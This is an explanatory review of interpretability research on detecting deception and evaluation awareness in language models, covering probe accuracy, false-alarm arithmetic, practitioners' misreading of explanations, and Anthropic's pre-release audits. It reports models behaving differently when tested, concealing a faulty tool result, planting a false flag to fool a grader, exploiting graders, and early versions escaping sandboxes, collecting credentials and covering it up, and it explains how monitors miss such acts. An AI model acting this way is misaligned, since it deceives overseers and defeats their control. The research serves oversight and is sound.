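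In misuse cases, the evidence is usually in the text, and a probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute. Activations are more useful when the text contains no evidence. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in situations that resembled a test. They then resampled the main model's written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like situations. In a smaller model, the gap after the same treatment was 65 points.

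Monitoring the reasoning for explicit mentions of a test would have found nothing. Linear probes trained on examples unrelated to coding could still distinguish test-like situations, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 for the two models. This is good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the written reasoning. But assuming the probe scores follow bell curves, the better probe would catch only about 14% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

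### Why most alarms are false when deception is rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the model it monitors deceives its users in one response out of 10,000, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The detector flags 95 of these and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct.

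In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of responses that are deceptive, the share of correct alarms is

*dr* / [*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms in this example to be correct. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 32,000 honest responses without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

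The detector would also be poor at establishing whether the model deceives its users. It would flag 1.0094% of this model's responses and 1% of a completely honest model's. To tell the two models apart by counting alarms, a developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, and that rate shifts by far more when users start asking about different subjects.

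An alarm still raises the odds that a response is deceptive by a factor of 95, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. These odds are far too low to justify blocking a user or withdrawing a model, but they may well justify a closer look. A developer can use the detector as a first filter and send only the flagged responses, about 1% of the total, to a slower, more accurate check.

Suppose the second check, by a person or a capable language model, confirms 90% of the correct alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 86 deceptive responses and 100 honest ones remain, so 46% of the final alarms are correct. However, the two stages together miss 14 or 15 deceptive responses out of 100, compared with five for the detector alone. A developer can reduce these misses by lowering the detector's threshold and running more second checks.

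The improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If fiction confuses both, the second stage might wrongly confirm 20% of the false alarms. About 2,000 honest responses would then still be flagged, and only 4% of the final alarms would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues used a similar arrangement for requests about cyberattacks. The probe classified the clear cases, both positive and negative, and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of all cases, to a text monitor. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though with wide uncertainty.

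### The lack of certified lies

All of these calculations need a detection rate, and measuring one requires responses known to be deceptive. People can agree on most labels for harmful requests by reading the text, but deception is harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To apply this label, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

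Some behaviour that looks like a plan may be a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have worked out how to fool the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit. It is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag it.

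In other cases the model may only be playing a role. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark and the source of the known-facts dataset above, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent questioned by the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture, and assured the President that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest. When the researchers asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like these, it often said an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scenario has a similar weakness because its prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha.

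A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept saying so even when questioned. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, it was not lying when it repeated it.

Because of these doubts, the accuracy figures may overstate or understate how well probes detect lies. A probe that scores well on insider trading may have learned to detect role-play, while one that scores badly on MASK may be correctly classifying a performance as something other than a lie. Role-play is a weaker explanation for the results of Natarajan and colleagues, since the one Gemma model that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda tested found the MASK prompts more believable than the Gemini models did.

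Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around the problem and find that none is sufficient alone. Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could also train a false belief into the model and treat that belief as known, but such training sometimes fails, and checking whether it worked raises the original problem again.

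A model's written reasoning gives the clearest labels, because it sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. But a detector tested on such cases may only have learned to recognise the written plan, and any model that deceives without writing a plan down is labelled "honest". Lies that occur in ordinary use don't depend on artificial prompts, but they have many more possible explanations. Models that act as agents may eventually provide better evidence, since their actions can contradict what they tell people.

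Deception in language models may also have no single internal representation to detect. A chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it, because its search produces each move separately. If deception is similar, a probe could do well on every known kind and fail on the next. The researchers do not rule out that detectors trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones. They argue that a developer needs evidence that a detector works before relying on it to take a costly step, such as pausing deployment.

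### How reliable inspection could become

Researchers disagree about how much of this they can fix. In 2025, Amodei set a target of reliably detecting most model problems through interpretability by 2027. He hopes that, besides detecting lies, developers who can look inside models might block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of finding them one at a time, and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. Greater reliability could also allow financial and safety-critical uses in which a few mistakes would be very harmful.

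Neel Nanda doubts that interpretability will reliably find deceptive AI. In the introduction to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda said that models are so complex and messy that "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to give robust guarantees.

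These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a set of tools could detect most problems in models and still not guarantee catching one that deceives people skilfully. The evidence so far fits this fairly well. Detectors do well on harmful requests, which people can label in large numbers, and poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception. Whether Anthropic meets its target will depend a good deal on which problems it counts.

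*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nanda's team had by then moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer. The team measures progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal. It regrets having spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstruct activations, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for any practical use. The team had learned much more from tests such as the one on harmful intent. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also pointed to a case at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

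Some researchers objected to the change, although the team does not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop. One commenter on the post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, so research that must prove useful within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more specific criticism that researchers who study a model's internals have to build expensive tools and then compete on the same score as methods that only read its outputs. Work that improves the score survives, whether or not it produces any understanding.

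This criticism is somewhat persuasive for deception, where researchers lack a trustworthy score because of the ground-truth problem. Tests on known lies cannot show whether a detector will work on unknown ones, but understanding how a model produces a lie might. Nobody understands a commercial model that well yet, so this is a reason to continue the research, but not yet to rely on it.

Marks takes a position between the two camps. Marks argues that complete and precise explanations may not be much more valuable than vague ones, and that if interpretability is ever useful, vague explanations should be useful already. Marks expects most of the benefit to come where no dataset can isolate the behaviour in question. For example, a model that outputs its own best estimate of the truth will give the same answers as one that outputs what people believe, whenever those people are right. Examining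 the models' internals might distinguish them even if nobody can collect enough cases where their answers differ. Another commenter doubted that this situation would arise often in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned behaviour they do not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

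One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes detectors that read activations more necessary but also harder to test, because researchers find their clearest examples of deception in written reasoning.

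## How practitioners use explanations of their own models

A developer can compare a detector's score with a threshold, but most explanations need a person to interpret them. People can draw a false conclusion even from an accurate one. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with older tools such as SHAP, applied to models that make predictions from tables of data.

### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

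In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The exercise contained six problems common in data science. For example, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values, so the model learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to earn a lot. Five participants examined their model with SHAP. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read the model directly from charts.

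Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the effect at age 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all respondents considered it ready. No more than 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on any type of chart meant. The scrambled charts reassured one respondent with four years' experience,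 who wrote that they "don't see any red flags as confirmed by the explanations".

This study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools did more harm than good. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, which gave 119 practitioners similar data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The comparison group of 25 had only an ordinary programming notebook, while the rest also had SHAP charts, GAM charts or one of two interactive dashboards. The comparison group answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 41–44% in the other groups. It also spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while the others spent three to five.

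The researchers attribute this to *satisficing*, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. One question asked what the model had predicted for a particular person. A tempting wrong answer was that it had predicted a low income because the person had never married. The dashboards took more effort than the charts but did not improve accuracy.

The gap may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers designed some wrong answers to look right on the charts. The comparison group could also produce explanations, but its members had to find or write the code, and they read documentation and wrote code far more often than the others. The experiment therefore mostly compares ready-made explanations with ones that take effort to produce.

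### Showing people the whole model

Some of these errors might come from SHAP's complexity. If so, people should make fewer of them with a simpler model whose workings they can see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this on 3,800 members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, and some people also saw the weights.

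People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, people in all groups would have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it.

The model also wrongly added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms an apartment had. The researchers therefore showed people a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout.

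Yet the researchers had found the fault by reading those same weights, and they say this would have been harder with a hidden model. They were looking for apartments that the model would misprice, whereas the participants were trying to estimate a price. A visible model may therefore be more useful to a developer debugging it than to someone relying on it for decisions, though the experiments did not test developers.

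### When two methods disagree

Practitioners often have several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered methods to disagree when they picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the output. They didn't expect the scores to match, because different methods use different scales.

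The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several models, including a neural network that used seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict a risk score for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, facts that one method ranked high tended to rank low with the other for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where two methods usually gave the same word the same rank in fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. But on images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions instead of single pixels.

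Two explanation methods can disagree without either having failed, because they may answer different questions about an input, as a gradient and a SHAP score do. Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that users struggle because they have to translate their own question into a choice of technique.

Krishna's team showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant model to see how they chose between them. Participants relied on SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two, but chose one of the gradient methods only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

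Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses, from only 14 people, described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations in daily work. Seven people had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

### Why people accept wrong explanations

One cause is that people look for confirmation of what they already expect. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on passenger data from the *Titanic*. The novices mostly treated SHAP's charts as the truth about the model. The experts started from their own hypotheses and used SHAP to check them, and several stopped looking at the charts once they felt they understood enough.

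Despite their caution, several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two recognised that SHAP had helped to expose those problems. On ten questions about the model, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, though the groups were too small to establish a real difference. The novices had also studied the charts more closely, which helped in answering the questions. Harmanpreet Kaur worked on this study and those of 2020 and 2024, so the three are not fully independent evidence.

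People also mistake plausibility for faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it fits what a reader knows about the world, and faithful if it describes what the model computed. The two differ most when a model is faulty, because a faithful explanation should then look strange. One of the data scientists whom Krishna's team interviewed had seen two explanations of a loan refusal. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the other it counted against refusal. The data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That is a sensible view of how lending should work, but it isn't evidence of which explanation was right about the model. People who make the same mistake would be convinced by text that a natural language autoencoder had confabulated.

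Free choice among methods makes both problems worse. Suppose a model has a fault, and each of four methods has a 30% chance of missing it. If the methods err independently, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A developer who expects the model to be sound could then choose that method's explanation in good faith. Real methods share some of their errors, which would lower the figure. But practitioners have many methods to choose from. Respondents to a survey in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) named 16 techniques just for scoring inputs.

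People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to work out an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour, and their confidence did not correspond to their accuracy. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that people were least satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a prediction, even though these explanations improved their performance.

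### Explanations that helped

Some recent studies of language-model tools have found clear benefits from explanations. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) tested a system that explains why an AI agent failed at a programming task, using a diagram of the agent's steps, a written description and suggested fixes. Twenty people, half of them without a technical background, identified the root cause 89% of the time with these explanations and 42% of the time with the raw record of the agent's actions. They also understood the failures 2.8 times faster with the explanations. The system's explanations also did better than those from a general-purpose language model.

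Two smaller studies had similar results. *AgentStepper* (Hutter, 2026) presents a debugger that lets developers pause a coding agent and edit its prompts, and reports that it helped 12 participants interpret what agents had done. *XAgen* (2025) presents a tool for systems made of several agents. Eight participants found it easier to trace a failure to a particular agent or step with the tool, and then improved the system's configuration.

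These tools explain a record of events, which a user can check line by line, rather than the numbers inside a model. The results are therefore encouraging about explanations in general, but they don't show that people can read activations well. Explanations written by language models also don't always help. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers preferred error messages rewritten by a language model, but they did not fix significantly more errors or fix them significantly faster.

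In some cases, people have corrected a model through its internal concepts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts significantly improved a concept bottleneck model's assessments of knee arthritis from X-rays by correcting its scores for medical concepts. However, a list of concepts made for one task often doesn't transfer to another.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

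In *Position*'s survey, 44.1% of practitioners said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, though people who find explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also found that checking quality is a key difficulty for practitioners who work with language technology.

Better instruction may help a little. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten practitioners used a new tool successfully, and the study recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. But the data scientists in the 2020 survey had a tutorial too, and few understood the charts.

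*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help users understand the system and those that make users weigh the evidence for themselves. One remedy of the second kind is to have people write down their predictions in advance. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every apartment's price before they learned that there was a model. People who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes as well as the other participants did. This only suggests that predicting first helps, because the experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

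When people make their predictions seems to matter. In a pilot, people estimated each price just before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the simple visible model gave estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned its weights from earlier examples. A developer should therefore write predictions down before opening any charts. It would also help to state what result would count against each prediction, since the experts in the *Titanic* study also had hypotheses and sometimes clung to them.

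The evidence is stronger for warnings about unusual cases. In the fourth apartment experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some people to see a message pointing out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the model's weights no longer put them at a significant disadvantage. However, the researchers already knew which apartments to flag. A developer would need another way to find unusual cases, such as a second model trained to detect them.

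Comparing people who use a tool with a group that has none can expose a harmful explanation before people rely on it, though it does not improve anyone's reading of explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 242 people tried to predict an image classifier's decisions. Those who saw maps that highlighted visually prominent parts of the image, but carried no information about the classifier, predicted its decisions less well than those who saw no explanation. In AuditBench, a comparison with chat alone likewise showed that the automated investigators did worse with some tools.

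*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Practitioners would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong, and the training might remove a useful warning. *XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement as information about the model and offers a tool for investigating it.

Checking an explanation against independent evidence is more direct, provided that the evidence doesn't share the explanation's source of error. One participant in the 2020 study ran a statistical test on the effect of age, found that the result matched SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same data, including the false 38s, so its result was bound to match. Comparing 38-year-olds with people aged 37 and 39, or asking where the ages had come from, could have exposed the fault.

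## Reports of internal inspection before a model's release

Unlike researchers who plant a fault in an auditing game, a developer inspecting a new model before release doesn't know in advance what faults the model has, so it has to check each finding against other evidence, such as the training data, a second method or the model's behaviour after an intervention. The most detailed published accounts of such inspections come from Anthropic, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Many of them concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it.

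Google uses probes in Gemini for a different purpose, to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor concerns the model's written reasoning, not its activations. Anthropic's accounts are therefore evidence of what one company does, not of what is normal in the industry.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Sonnet 4.5 often said during safety tests that it might be being tested, which made its good behaviour weak evidence of how it would act in real use. Anthropic's researchers looked for the internal representations behind these remarks. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, they found features for fake or suspicious content. They then steered the model away from such representations and ran safety tests again. Anthropic's system card for the model reports more misbehaviour in some of these tests, though no more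 than earlier Claude models had shown.

The increase suggests that recognising tests had made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat better behaved than it was. But a feature for suspicious content probably also helps a model notice when a user is trying to manipulate it, so suppressing the feature could make the model easier to manipulate as well as less aware of the test. Strong steering can also damage a model. The steered results therefore do not directly measure behaviour in real use, although a small increase is more reassuring than a large one.

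Researchers can run a similar experiment on a model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment. The model took covert actions more often when researchers deleted passages about being tested, and less often when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The effect was only partial, and one explanation the speaker offers is that the model may still be aware of the test after the visible passages are deleted.

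Longterm Wiki reports that training OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%, while evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both pairs of figures describe the same tests, the increase in detected awareness could explain at most 2.2 percentage points of the 12.6-point drop in covert actions. Unspoken awareness that the researchers did not detect could explain more.

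Anthropic made steering against a model's awareness of being tested a regular part of its audits. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reports running most of the evaluations behind its safety argument with and without this steering. The company found that explicit reasoning about tests had a moderate effect on the model's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with misuse. It concluded that this awareness was not hiding important problems, citing more realistic tests, its interpretability tools and data from pilot use.

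According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not meaningfully assess Opus 4.6's alignment because the model recognised tests so often. This doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion, but it means outsiders have to take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

### Replies in Russian

Some early versions of Opus 4.6, saved partway through training, occasionally answered English prompts in another language. Anthropic's researchers investigated this during the audit with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the mention of vodka was not the cause.

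Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted how often the NLA mentioned each language in five conversations, which ended with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Confabulation is an unlikely explanation, because an NLA that tended to mention foreign languages regardless of the reply would also have mentioned the wrong ones.

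The model seemed to persistently treat the user's real first language as something other than English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

This finding is well supported, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. Retraining the model without them would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour. The NLA's contribution is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to a question-answering tool would have led them to the same idea. But an engineer who saw the model reply to English prompts in Russian might have searched the training data for similar examples without using the NLA.

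The researchers also used the NLA on another odd behaviour, in which Opus 4.6 calculated the right answer to a mathematics problem, 24, and then repeatedly wrote 48. Anthropic had observed such cases during training and named them "answer thrashing". The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers attached.

### A tool result of 492

Anthropic's automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a software tool's output when that output was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

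The answer alone could mean that the model trusted its own arithmetic or that it had decided to conceal the tool's failure. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later used that answer. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which traces how features affect one output without relying on the NLA. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. They influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's result, which ended in 92.

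Two methods therefore agree on where the answer came from, but the evidence about deception is weaker. The NLA's text referred to deception and to an incorrect result, though only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That conclusion relies on the NLA finding no such references at earlier tokens, and NLAs miss a good deal.

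It is also a more charitable description than the system card's, where Anthropic lists falsifying tool results as "locally deceptive" behaviour. Both descriptions could be right, because a user who asked for a program's result and got the model's own arithmetic has been misled whether or not the model planned it.

### A flag for the grader

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, included transcripts from the model's training. In one, the task forbade macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer code, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA's text described this variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing about one.

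Anyone who read the script could see that the flag was false, so the NLA added only a motive. The motive matters because the same line could have been left over from a draft without a macro, but the NLA is the main evidence for that motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied unspoken awareness of grading further in Opus 4.6, using an artificial task about odd and even numbers. Their experiments support the idea that an NLA can detect such awareness, but not that it correctly identified the reason for this flag in a different model. A more direct test would be to steer Mythos Preview away from the idea of a grader and see whether it still wrote the false line.

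### Measuring unspoken awareness

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair. The test is whether the model will use the affair to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

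To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6's transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

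The researchers also applied the method to 50 transcripts of real use of Claude Code, a programming tool, within Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this rate as roughly the level of noise and found that measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

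With only 50 transcripts, the noise level is uncertain. Two cases in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 14% for the true rate, so a result just above 5% may be noise. The larger differences between evaluations are more informative.

The size of the percentages also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the judge flags each description independently with probability *q*, it flags a transcript with probability

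1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

When *q* is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. Sampling 500 tokens instead of 50 would raise it to 39%, with no change in the model. The judge flagged only 4% of the Claude Code transcripts, which is some reassurance about its accuracy. If 3% of its verdicts were false alarms on every kind of text, it would have flagged 78% of them by the same formula.

A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model recognised a fifth of the tests, or that it assigned a 20% probability to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. Even then, the sampling must be similar, because 50 tokens cover much more of a short answer than of a long one.

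### Changing how much a situation resembles a test

Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers varied conditions that should make this more or less likely and checked whether the measure changed as expected. One such check compared evaluations with real use. It included a harder set of real conversations that can look a lot like alignment tests, because Anthropic's systems had flagged them for harmful content or attempts to get past the model's refusals.

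For the next check, the researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added this difference and fell when they subtracted it. This held even for two sets of exam questions on which the model never wrote about being tested.

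The researchers also re-examined nine alignment evaluations from the original audit. Six had shown almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, both measured and written awareness fell steadily as the researchers increased the steering against it.

The steering result is less independent than it appears, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. An NLA that accurately described the added direction would pass this check even if the direction had little to do with how the model normally recognises tests. The fall in written awareness helps, because it shows that the direction also affects what the model writes.

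For the last check, Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. This is better evidence than the steering because the researchers changed only the prompts, not the activations.

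Together, these checks make it likely that the measure tracks something real, but they reveal less about how much it misses. A model's written remarks offer a rare opportunity to count the misses, and there were many on the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less awareness than the model put in writing. The small sample of tokens is only part of the reason. The NLA's text showed no sign of awareness even at tokens right next to the written remarks, and the researchers have not explained why.

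A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that answers a question about the whole transcript may combine clues it had not combined at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might work as well.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

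Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a chapter on the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of third-party notes on the card, says the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, reports that an automated system regularly sampled transcripts during training and monitored them using features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Such a system can cover far more text than an NLA, but only for concepts that someone has chosen in advance.

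Early versions of Mythos Preview broke out of restricted environments, collected credentials and covered up what they had done. *Overview*, also from these notes, reports that the final version did so much less. It adds that internal representations of positive emotions made the model act more impulsively, while those of negative emotions made it more cautious. This could help a developer change the behaviour, but behavioural tests can measure the improvement without internal inspection.

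According to *Evaluation Awareness*, internal inspection indicated that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural audit. The model also wrote about tests roughly 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this difference mostly to more refusals and different phrasing, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

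Written remarks may also be a less reliable guide with this model than with earlier ones. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained both Mythos and Opus 4.7 on signals that depended on their written reasoning, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. However, Anthropic's later system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more written awareness of being tested than in earlier models.

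Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that inspection of the model's internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough, because it already represents them as forbidden. However, this representation may play no part in the model's decisions, which researchers could test by steering against it.

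Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises another finding from the Mythos 5 card. In coding tasks where the model could easily exploit the grader, it had hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes and actively tried to exploit the grader in 6%. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance through added caveats and displays of openness, but not the code itself.

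Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they are the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic inspected the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being evaluated to a particular choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

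Those four figures come from one scale, so readers can compare them. Each method counts something different, though, so readers can't simply combine these four with the earlier figures to show a trend.

| Model | What counts as awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | At least one of 50 NLA descriptions refers to a test | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
| Mythos Preview | The model privately considers that it may be in a test | About 29% of audit transcripts |
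| Mythos 5 | Hidden awareness of grading in coding tasks with an easily exploited grader | About 24% of training episodes |
| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of a test shapes a substantive choice | 43% of audit transcripts |

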